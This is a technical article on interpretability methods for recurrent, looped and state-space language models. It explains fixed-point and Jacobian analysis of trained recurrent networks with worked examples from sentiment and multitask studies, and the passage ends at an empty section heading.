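# Interpretability Methods for Recurrent, Looped and State-Space Models

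## What are recurrent, looped and state-space models, and what do they change for interpretation?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by identifying what the network represents internally and which computations turn those representations into behaviour. Most recent work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which each piece of text passes once through a stack of distinct layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field's methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and noted that researchers had developed and tested them mostly on transformer language models. A recurrent model instead applies the same weights repeatedly, carrying an intermediate result from each application to the next. Some models do this from one word to the next, others do it several times for the same word,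 and a few take their own internal vectors as input in place of written text.

Researchers looked inside recurrent models before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, and that around 2015 Andrej Karpathy and others found single neurons in such networks that tracked quotation marks or line length. Transformers replaced these networks after 2017, and most interpretability work shifted to transformers.

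Recurrence has since returned at scale. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use recurrent layers in place of most of their attention layers. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab announced an open-weights model that runs its middle layers three times for every token and fits on a laptop, and published tests of how looping affects monitoring. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model for code. The press has reported that GPT-6 Astra also loops its layers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Looping is attractive because it can reduce training compute. Sebastian Raschka's September 2026 review of looped designs cites scaling experiments in which looped models needed roughly 7 to 18% less training compute than conventional models of matched size to reach the same loss.

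### An ordinary transformer and the tools for it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A transformer then updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. After layer ℓ, a token's vector is therefore a running sum:

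h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's initial embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of layer k's two modules. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The formula omits normalisation, which for a fixed input mostly rescales the terms. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model samples the next token from those scores, appends it to the input, and repeats the process. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine each module's contribution separately.

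In a transformer, tokens interact only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every pair of positions a head computes a weight A_{t,t'}, which is the share of earlier position t' in the head's output at position t. For a text of T tokens, these weights form a T-by-T table per head, which researchers can print and inspect.

Researchers have several standard tools for analyzing these quantities. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech or sentiment, from the activations at one layer. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also fit almost any labels, so careful studies train the probe on random labels as a baseline.

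The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state, as if it were the final state, to see which token scores highest. The output matrix is meant for final-layer vectors, so readings from early layers can be misleading. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the state by the model's average Jacobian, then applies the output matrix. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer.

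A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers adopted it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, while dictionary entries, called features, tend to be easier to name. Barez and colleagues warn that an accurate reconstruction can still misrepresent the model's computation.

Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's output. The researcher stores an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on a different input. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the activation carries information that the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that the open-source library TransformerLens makes such swaps routine by providing hooks that cache or replace activations during a forward pass.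 A steering vector is a cruder intervention, added to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction, such as towards or away from refusing a request. Steering vectors often lose their effect on tasks unlike the ones used to produce them.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A well-known example is the pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in the prompt. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of the model's computational graph, which they require to be acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to its starting point. A recurrent model's graph, drawn in the obvious way, contains such a path.

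### Recurrence over time

The classic recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed size:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

A recurrent network computes each new state h_t from the previous state h_{t-1} and the current input x_t, using the same function F at every step. In Elman's simple recurrent network of 1990, F multiplies the old state and the input by one learned matrix each, adds the results and passes the sum through a squashing function. Everything the network retains about the first 100 tokens has to fit into h_100, because that state is its only source of information about them when it processes token 101.

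A nonlinear F makes training slow, because step 500 has to wait for step 499. State-space layers get around this with an update that is linear in the state:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

The matrix A_t controls how much of the old state is kept, B_t determines what the current token adds, and C_t produces the layer's output y_t. Because the update is linear, hardware can process a whole training text in parallel. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, these quantities vary with the input, so one token can have a lasting effect on the state and the next almost none. RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, also combines a decaying state with new input from each token.

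Linear-attention layers belong to the same group, but their hidden state is a matrix S_t that works as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key k_t and a value v_t, and the layer adds their outer product v_t k_tᵀ to the table. To read, it multiplies S_t by a query vector, and a query that resembles k_t returns something close to v_t. If the layer only ever adds, the table fills up and entries blur into each other. Gated DeltaNet therefore erases before it writes:

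S_t = α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The factor α_t, between 0 and 1, scales down every entry in the table, while β_t controls how far the new value replaces the old one under the same key. If the key has unit length and β_t = 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, so a query equal to k_t returns exactly v_t. A state write is the change that one token makes to the state.

These layers replace attention modules and leave the residual stream unchanged. A Mamba or RWKV model is still a stack of layers, each with its own weights and hidden state. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest.

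### Recurrence over depth

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to each token before producing an output. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to Raschka, older recurrent networks carry a state from one token to the next, whereas a looped transformer passes each token's representation through the same layers again and uses attention to move information between tokens.

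Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this type, Huginn. Two opening layers, the prelude P, turn the prompt x into an embedded input e. A core block R of four layers then runs r times, starting from random noise s_0, and two closing layers, the coda C, turn the last state into next-token probabilities p:

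e = P(x),  s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) for i = 1, …, r,  p = C(s_r)

During training, the researchers drew the number of loops, r, at random, with a mean of 32, so that a user could later run fewer or more loops.

The input e enters R on every pass. Geiping and colleagues justify this by analogy with gradient descent, which needs the data at each step. Other looped models use the input only at the start. In ByteDance's Ouro, for example, the embedded prompt is the starting state, and each later pass receives only the previous pass's output, h_{i+1} = f(h_i). Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop.

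The difference affects interventions on the state. In a carry loop, the state holds the only copy of the prompt, while a re-read loop receives a clean copy on the next pass. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this by adding noise at the entry to the loop. Noise with four times the norm of the entry state was enough to make every carry model they tested produce broken or unrelated text, while noise with fifty times the norm left the re-read models largely unaffected. An intervention in Huginn may therefore target the right place and still show no effect, because later passes repair the damage.

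Unrolling turns a loop back into something that looks like an ordinary network: the researcher draws each repeated application as a separate node, with the same weights in every copy. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call one application of a layer a virtual layer, so 2 layers looped 8 times give 16 virtual layers. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers, of which 12 run three times per token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*. A token passes the other 12 once and the looped ones 36 times in total, which makes 48 virtual layers. Other models stretch fewer weights further:

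| Model | Layers run once | Looped layers | Passes | Virtual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 12 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

The unrolled graph is acyclic, so the formal definition of a circuit applies to it again, but its size can vary. The Universal Transformer can stop early on some tokens and continue on others. Ouro has a learned exit gate for the same purpose, although Raschka points out that the released code runs all four passes before selecting an output. Classic recurrent networks unroll along the text instead of the stack, with one copy of F per token, so a long document produces a very long graph.

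### Continuous thoughts

Ordinary models already have a slow form of recurrence, because each token they write becomes part of the next input. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, this chain of thought serves as working memory that people can read. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the tokens for part of the reasoning and uses the model's final-layer vector at one position as the input at the next, x_{t+1} = h_t. This vector, called a continuous thought, can hold far more information than a single token, but it has no fixed translation into words.

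This is recurrence over time, since each thought occupies its own position in the sequence and passes through the full stack of layers once. Later positions can still attend directly to earlier thoughts. One intermediate design, a "full-bandwidth" transformer from August 2026 that Raschka describes, keeps the sampled token and uses a learned gate to blend its embedding with the previous token's final hidden state.

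### Three assumptions under strain

The tools above rely on three properties built into an ordinary transformer: each layer has its own weights and role, each activation occurs once per token, and information moves between tokens through visible attention weights. Recurrence weakens some of these properties more than others, depending on where the repetition takes place.

Looping mainly affects the link between a layer and its role. In ordinary transformers, depth helps indicate what a layer does. Blayney and colleagues summarise earlier work in which mixing across tokens often peaks in the early layers and the late layers refine the next-token prediction. Interpretability tools make use of depth too. Barez and colleagues report, for example, that the Jacobian lens gives its most informative readings between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But layer 10 of Ouro-2.6B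 runs at four depths, as virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154, and the architecture does not guarantee that it has the same role each time. Changing its weights alters all four passes, so a researcher who wants to disable it on only the second pass has to intervene on activations.

Looping also makes the logit lens easier to use. In an ordinary transformer, the lens is an approximation because the output head never received intermediate states in training. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that every pass in a looped model ends at the same point in the network as the final pass, so the model's own output path can read the state after each pass directly. But the state after one pass can still differ a good deal from the state after four, and the lens is still an approximation for states in the middle of the block.

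As for the second condition, "the activation of layer 10 at token 7" refers to one vector in an ordinary transformer but four in Ouro, one for each pass. Raschka reports some practical evidence that the vectors differ between passes. When Nanbeige's developers tried to share the stored attention keys and values between its two passes, the model got worse. Using any interpretability tool therefore requires specifying the pass as well as the layer and token. A probe has to be trained on activations from a particular pass, a sparse autoencoder can be trained on one pass or on all of them pooled, and a steering vector can be added on one pass or on every pass.

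The choice of which loop to examine can decide the result. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes small looped transformers that track the state of a symbolic machine through a series of actions. In ten of these models, the researchers took the internal state at position 8 and loop 8, the loop at which that position's answer first becomes correct, and swapped it between two inputs. For every model, the rest of the run followed the swapped-in state exactly in all 237 test pairs. But answers computed early had faded by loop 32, so a probe on the final loop alone would have found little trace of a state that controlled the rest of the run.

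Continuous thoughts pose a different problem because their positions have no words attached. Each activation still occurs once per position, but a researcher cannot sort activations by token or check an interpretation against the text.

The third condition, visible movement between tokens, holds in looped transformers, which have one attention table for each head on each pass, but fails in recurrent and state-space layers. An attention layer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so a researcher can remove those for token 5 and measure the effect at token 500. In a Mamba layer, token 5's contribution has by then gone through 495 further updates of a state that also holds information from other tokens. The update equation doesn't supply a table of weights to inspect, and patching the state replaces the layer's whole memory of the text at once. In a hybrid such as Qwen3.5,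 the attention tables look complete, but information may still travel through the recurrent layers between two tokens that the tables show as unlinked.

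## How does fixed-point analysis explain a trained recurrent network?

A researcher can run a recurrent layer's update from any state, with any input, for any number of steps, although the layer has no attention weights to inspect. The layer is a dynamical system, and mathematicians usually begin studying such systems by finding their fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) turned this approach into a procedure for trained neural networks. Neuroscientists have since applied it to networks trained on the laboratory tasks they give to monkeys, and a few groups have applied it to networks that process text.

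A trained network's update may involve a thousand interacting units, and it can behave very differently in different regions of state space. A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself. Near a fixed point, the update acts almost exactly like multiplying the state's displacement from that point by a matrix. Linear algebra fully describes the effect of repeatedly multiplying by a matrix, so a list of fixed points with a matrix for each can serve as a rough map of the whole computation.

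### The procedure

The network computes h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t). The researcher first holds the input constant at x, because each input value gives a different update and can have different fixed points. For a network that receives brief pulses, researchers usually set x to zero to study what happens between pulses.

The search then uses an auxiliary function:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point and nowhere else. (Sussillo and Barak wrote their networks in continuous time, where F is a velocity, so their q is ½|F(h)|².) With the weights frozen, the researcher starts from some state h and adjusts it to reduce q until q stops falling. Simply running the network until it settles finds only the points that attract nearby states, and running the dynamics backwards finds those that repel in every direction. Neither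 finds the points that attract in some directions and repel in others, which are also important.

Because q usually has many minima, the search has to start from many states. Researchers normally take these states from runs of the network on its own task, since a fixed point that the network never comes near is unlikely to explain its behaviour. They then discard duplicates, because many searches end at the same point, and results whose q is too large. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a small-scale version that ran six searches for each of two rhythms, grouped the results by distance, and required q to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

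Some searches stop at a small but nonzero q. The state still moves there, but perhaps too slowly to matter over the length of a task. Sussillo and Barak kept these slow points and analysed them in the same way as fixed points.

At each remaining point h*, the researcher computes the Jacobian J, whose entry J_ij = ∂F_i/∂h_j gives the effect of a small change in unit j on unit i one step later. If the state is a small distance δ from h*, then

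δ_{t+1} ≈ J δ_t

The last step is to find the eigenvectors of J, the directions that J stretches or shrinks without turning. If J r = λ r, a displacement along r is multiplied by λ at each step, and so by λᵏ after k steps. It shrinks if |λ| is below 1, grows if |λ| is above 1 and stays the same if λ = 1. If λ is complex, the displacement also rotates.

A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, meaning that nearby states return to it. If every eigenvalue is larger than 1, the point repels in all directions, and if some are smaller and some larger, it is a saddle. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) describes saddles as sitting on the borders between basins of attraction, each of which is the set of states that flow to a particular attractor. A saddle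 with a single unstable direction can implement a decision because it draws states in from many sides and then sends them one of two ways.

Eigenvalues also give a memory time. A displacement along an eigenvector falls to 1/e of its size, about 37%, after

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps. For λ = 0.5 this is 1.4 steps, for λ = 0.99 about 100, and for λ = 0.999 about 1,000. To store a continuous quantity, a network needs a direction in which λ is very close to 1. A line of fixed points has exactly this property, because a state pushed from one point on the line to its neighbour stays there. If the surrounding states also return to the line, it is a line attractor.

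Each eigenvalue has a left eigenvector ℓ as well, which satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. The ordinary (right) eigenvector r gives the direction in which a lasting change appears. The left one determines how much of an incoming push goes into that change. With the two scaled so that ℓᵀr = 1, a push b has this effect after k steps:

Jᵏ b = Σ_a λ_aᵏ r_a (ℓ_aᵀ b)

Terms with small λ soon vanish. What remains of the push is its dot product with the left eigenvectors of the slow directions.

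Eigenvalues describe long-run behavior, which can differ from the first few steps. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the procedure to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model that processes a single image over a series of internal steps. Every eigenvalue was below 1 at every fixed point, yet some displacements grew on the first step before decaying. Untrained copies of the model also had attracting fixed points. Finding an attractor is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism unless the researcher also checks an untrained network or shows that the trained one uses the attractor.

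### One unit that stores one bit

The whole procedure fits on a page for a network with a single unit:

h' = tanh(2h + x)

With x = 0, a fixed point satisfies h = tanh(2h), which has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.958. The Jacobian is the slope of the update, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)), which at a fixed point equals 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so any small displacement doubles at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.958 the slope is 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth at each step and both points are stable. Without input, the unit ends up at one of two values and stays there, so it stores one bit.

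Suppose the unit is at +0.958 and receives a pulse that lasts for one step.

| | Pulse of −1 | Pulse of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pulse | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Pulse step | 0.724 | −0.795 |
| 1 step later | 0.895 | −0.920 |
| 2 steps later | 0.946 | −0.951 |
| 3 steps later | 0.956 | −0.956 |

The effect of the weaker pulse disappears after a few steps, while the stronger pulse flips the bit. A pulse flips the bit only if it pushes the state past the unstable point at 0, which takes a pulse more negative than −1.915. The state recovers slowly from a pulse just short of that threshold. After a pulse of −1.9, the state is at 0.015 and needs eight more steps to climb back above 0.94.

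The example also shows why starting states matter. Minimising q reaches the point at 0 only when it starts between about −0.44 and 0.44. None of the states in the table is in that range, so a search started from those two runs would find both memories but miss the boundary between them.

Holding the input at −1 instead of pulsing it removes the upper memory and the boundary, leaving only one fixed point, near −0.995. The state drops to 0.724, then 0.42, then −0.16, so three steps of this input flip the bit, although one step has no lasting effect. At a held input of −0.55, the upper fixed point has only just disappeared, and the state still moves by less than 0.01 per step near h = 0.72, which is therefore a slow point with no fixed point nearby.

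### Three bits and a moving average

Sussillo and Barak tested the procedure on a larger version of the same task. They trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network had to be able to store any of the eight combinations of three bits. They collected states from runs that covered all the transitions between combinations, started searches from 600 of these states and found 26 distinct fixed points.

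Eight of these were stable, one for each combination. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. When the researchers started the network just to either side of a saddle, it moved to one memory or another. The eight memories form the corners of a cube, which has only 12 edges, so some pairs of neighbouring memories had more than one saddle between them, though nobody had designed the network that way.

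To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak studied one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and increased the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until at some size it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The saddle acts as a threshold, like the one at −1.915 in the one-bit unit, but in a thousand dimensions.

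A second network, with 200 units, was trained to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies set by a constant input. Its state circled a fixed point at some distance and never approached it, but the linear analysis still worked. At the fixed point for each frequency, the Jacobian had two unstable directions that together formed a rotation, and the speed of that rotation closely matched the target frequency.

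The third task showed why slow points matter. A network of 100 units received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two, which requires storing two continuous numbers. Sussillo and Barak found only two true fixed points and a sheet of slow points on which the state drifted, rather than the flat sheet of fixed points expected from the textbook solution. The drift was so slow that they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to map it, compared with about 30 seconds for an ordinary trial. They then replaced the network with a set of linear systems, using the one for whichever of 2,000 slow points was nearest at each moment. These systems stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but shifting the previous pulse into the "one before last" position gave an error of 0.074, eleven times larger, so the linear account fits that half of the computation less well.

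### Choosing which evidence to count

Many decisions depend on one piece of information and not on another available at the same time. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied such decisions in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed two monkeys a cloud of moving, coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a region involved in choosing eye movements.

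A common hypothesis held that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this region. The recordings did not fit that. Strong motion shifted the neural population further when motion was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet the strong, irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. (The colour signal in one of the two monkeys was ambiguous on this point.)

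Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task, specifying the correct answers but not how to compute them. Fixed-point analysis of the network found an approximate line attractor in each context, and position along the line represented the evidence accumulated so far. The left eigenvector for the direction along the line, which they called the selection vector, changed with context. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a later analysis of this mechanism, gives the lasting effect of a pulse i on the choice as the dot product s · i, where s is the selection vector. This follows from the formula above.

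Two numbers are enough to see how this works. Let c be the position along the line and m the momentary motion signal. When motion matters, suppose that each step adds half of m to c and also halves m:

c' = c + 0.5m,  m' = 0.5m

A motion pulse of size 1 moves c to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually to 1, while m fades to 0. The selection vector is (1, 1), and its dot product with the pulse (0, 1) is 1. When colour matters, the first equation has no 0.5m term. The same pulse still enters and fades, but c does not change. The selection vector is now (1, 0), and the dot product is 0. The line and the direction along it are the same in both cases.

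The trained network followed this pattern, with a selection vector that favoured the motion input in one context and the colour input in the other. The mechanism also explains why the recorded population activity moved away from the choice axis while the dots were on screen and returned to it, further along, by the time they disappeared. This mechanism could produce the monkeys' behaviour, but that does not show that their brains use it. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models directly to such recordings and found that an account in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context performed as well as one in which the context slightly altered the inputs.

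### Adding up the words of a review

Language is a harder case because the input changes at every step and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They used a plain recurrent network and three gated ones (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN), whose learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. They trained each on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

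In the main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the network's states across 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained network spread over many more dimensions. When the researchers started the trained network in a state from the test set and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 fixed points for each architecture. These points lay along a curve that ran in the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along it changed the prediction.

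At each of these points, one eigenvalue was very close to 1, with a memory time of roughly 1,000 words. The next two had memory times of about 100 words, and the rest had shorter ones. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the formula above, a word at the start of such a review keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction by the end, but only 17% in a direction with a memory time of 100 words.

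A word x immediately changes the state by J_inp x, where J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input. Its lasting effect is the dot product of that vector with the slowest left eigenvector. This dot product had one sign for positive words such as "amazing", the opposite sign for negative words such as "horrible", and a value near zero for neutral words. The corresponding right eigenvector pointed along the line, so each word moves the state along the line by an amount that depends on its sentiment, and the final position is roughly the sum of these movements.

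This is also how a bag-of-words classifier works. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights regardless of word order. The accuracy figures support the comparison. The bag-of-words model reached 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.84% for the best recurrent network, and it beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB.

Linear analysis of line attractors needs care because the theorem that guarantees a qualitative match between a nonlinear system and its linear version near a fixed point does not cover eigenvalues of size exactly 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore compared the LSTM directly with its linearised version. Over a single step, the linearised version's prediction was off by about 10%. Over a whole review the errors built up, and it classified much worse than the original, so it describes the mechanism but cannot replace the network. However, a linear model trained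 from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so addition is good enough for most of the task.

### What "not" does

A running total cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". In a follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and accuracy fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The gated networks were evidently using word order.

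To isolate the effect, they invented a toy language in which ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a network to keep a running total over random strings of 50 words. It had the expected line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, where the same word had a different effect. For example, "good" raised the total by 1 when the state was on the line but lowered it by 1 after "not" had pushed the state away. The state returned to the line one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching the number of words each modifier affects.

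Real reviews come without a list of modifiers, so the researchers needed a way to find them. They took a GRU trained on Yelp and started it at a point on the line. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much J_inp changed after the network had read that word. A large change meant that the network would process whatever came next differently. The measure picked out "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with some less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". ("Zero" makes sense in a review, since it often comes before "stars".)

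Nearly all the displacements that these words caused lay in a plane: two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of their variance. Negating words lay on one side of the plane and intensifying words on the other. The displacement faded with average memory times of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other, and the state was back near the line within 5 to 10 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expressed the change in the network's sensitivity as

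J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p ((h − h*)ᵀ m_p) A_p

Here h* is a point on the line, each m_p is a direction away from the line, and each A_p is a fixed matrix that describes how sensitivity to every word changes. The effect grows as the state moves away from the line along m_p and fades as it returns. Three terms captured 98% of the variation across modifier words.

These results are correlational, so the researchers also removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier directions at every step. The network still added up sentiment but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell to its level on shuffled text. Removing random directions instead had a negligible effect.

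They also built the explanation into a simpler model, a bag-of-words classifier, by adding extra word weights that switch on after a modifier and fade exponentially, with similar adjustments for the start and end of a review. On Yelp, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, the extended model reached 90.75%, beating the GRU but not the LSTM.

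The same analysis produced the adjustments for the start and end. The network's learned starting state was far from the line and had much the same effect as the word "extremely", so opening words counted for more. Removing that displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. Closing words also counted for more, because each sentiment word's initial effect on the output took about 50 steps to settle down to its lasting value.

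Fixed points alone would not have revealed this, because the modifier directions are not among the two dimensions that dominate the network's activity, and the states that matter are transient. The researchers used the line attractor as a reference to measure how far those states depart from it.

### Reusing the same dynamics for several tasks

The networks discussed so far each performed one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks adapted from experiments on humans and animals. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate rule input indicates the current task.

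Apart from noise, the inputs in these tasks stay constant within each period of a trial and change abruptly between periods. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, this makes fixed-point analysis suitable for such networks, because each period has its own constant input and therefore its own set of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues accepted slow points as well as true fixed points, with q from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹⁵.

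In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the state sits at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points before the stimulus appears. The stimulus moves the state outward in the direction shown. When the stimulus disappears, the state settles on the ring, and its position there stores the direction. During the delay, the ring is perpendicular to the readout weights, so the stored direction does not affect the output. The signal to respond tilts the ring so that the readout weights pick up the position, and the network outputs the direction.

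The ring during the delay and the ring during the response exist under different inputs, so they might not be the same object. To check, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs in steps of 5% and searched for fixed points at every step. A ring was present throughout and moved smoothly from one position to the other. They then compared tasks by blending their rule inputs in the same way, and found that MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring. They call such a reusable structure a dynamical motif. Two categorisation tasks shared a different motif, a pair of stable points that stored only the stimulus's category, not its exact direction. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

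In this test, a smooth transition is good evidence that two tasks share a motif, but a jump does not show that their motifs are separate. For DelayAnti and ReactPro, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly partway through the blend, which suggests two motifs. The researchers tried only the straight path between the two inputs, though, and they point out that another path might have connected the fixed points smoothly.

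Interventions gave stronger support. Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by the task periods in which their activity varied most, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing a group active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. It barely moved the fixed points of the earlier stimulus period, but the ring no longer tilted towards the readout. Silencing a group associated with "anti" responses left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

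If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task with very little training. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and trained only the new task's rule input, a vector with one number per unit. The networks learned MemoryAnti. Pretraining on just two tasks, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, worked about as well, because together they supply the reversal and the memory that MemoryAnti needs. Networks pretrained without any "anti" task learned much more slowly or failed. The method worked less well for two tasks that required matching one stimulus to another, because each relied on a motif that no other task used.

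## When does fixed-point analysis give a wrong or incomplete explanation?

The most convincing results above combine a list of fixed points with interventions on the network. These interventions matter because a search can miss fixed points, and those it finds may disappear once the network receives input. The linear approximation around each fixed point is also accurate only near that point. Even a correct account of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task.

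### What the search misses

Minimising q from many starting states never guarantees that every fixed point will be found. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, showed how to find all of them for one class of network with piecewise-linear units. An example is a unit that outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Each combination of "on" and "off" units defines a region of state space in which the update is linear. The researcher solves a set of linear equations for each region, and the solution is a fixed point if it lies inside that region.

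With N units there are 2ᴺ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, so nobody can check them all. Pals and colleagues cut the number by assuming that the recurrent weight matrix has low rank R, which confines the lasting activity to an R-dimensional subspace. Each unit's threshold slices that subspace once, and N slices produce at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,R)

regions, where C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. For 100 units this gives 5,051 regions at rank 2 but about 79 million at rank 5, and Pals and colleagues accept that the cost may be too high even at moderate rank.

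The method found all 17 fixed points of a rank-2 network that had learned to remember one of eight angles. An approximate search algorithm with the same computing budget usually missed some. But the guarantee does not extend to LSTMs or GRUs, and the method does not look for slow points, which *Opening the Black Box* needed to explain the moving-average task.

Researchers who use slow points must also choose the largest q at which a point still counts as slow. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe a three-bit memory network whose slowest points clustered at the eight memories. When they changed the tolerance, more points appeared in between. The same network can therefore seem to have eight isolated memories or a more continuous structure, depending on the tolerance.

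The one-unit network h' = tanh(2h + x) is a small example of the problem. When x is held at −0.6, q has a minimum of about 0.0006 at h = 0.74. This point passes a tolerance of 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. The slope of the update at this point is exactly 1, which normally indicates a permanent memory, yet the state still moves by 0.034 per step there.

This is not a coincidence. The gradient of q is

∇q = (J − I)ᵀ (F(h) − h)

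The gradient of the search objective is zero at a minimum. If F(h) − h is not zero there, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Any search that converges on a slow point will therefore find such an eigenvalue, whether or not the network uses that region to store anything. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to run the network from the slow point and measure how far the state drifts over a trial.

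### Points that exist only under some inputs

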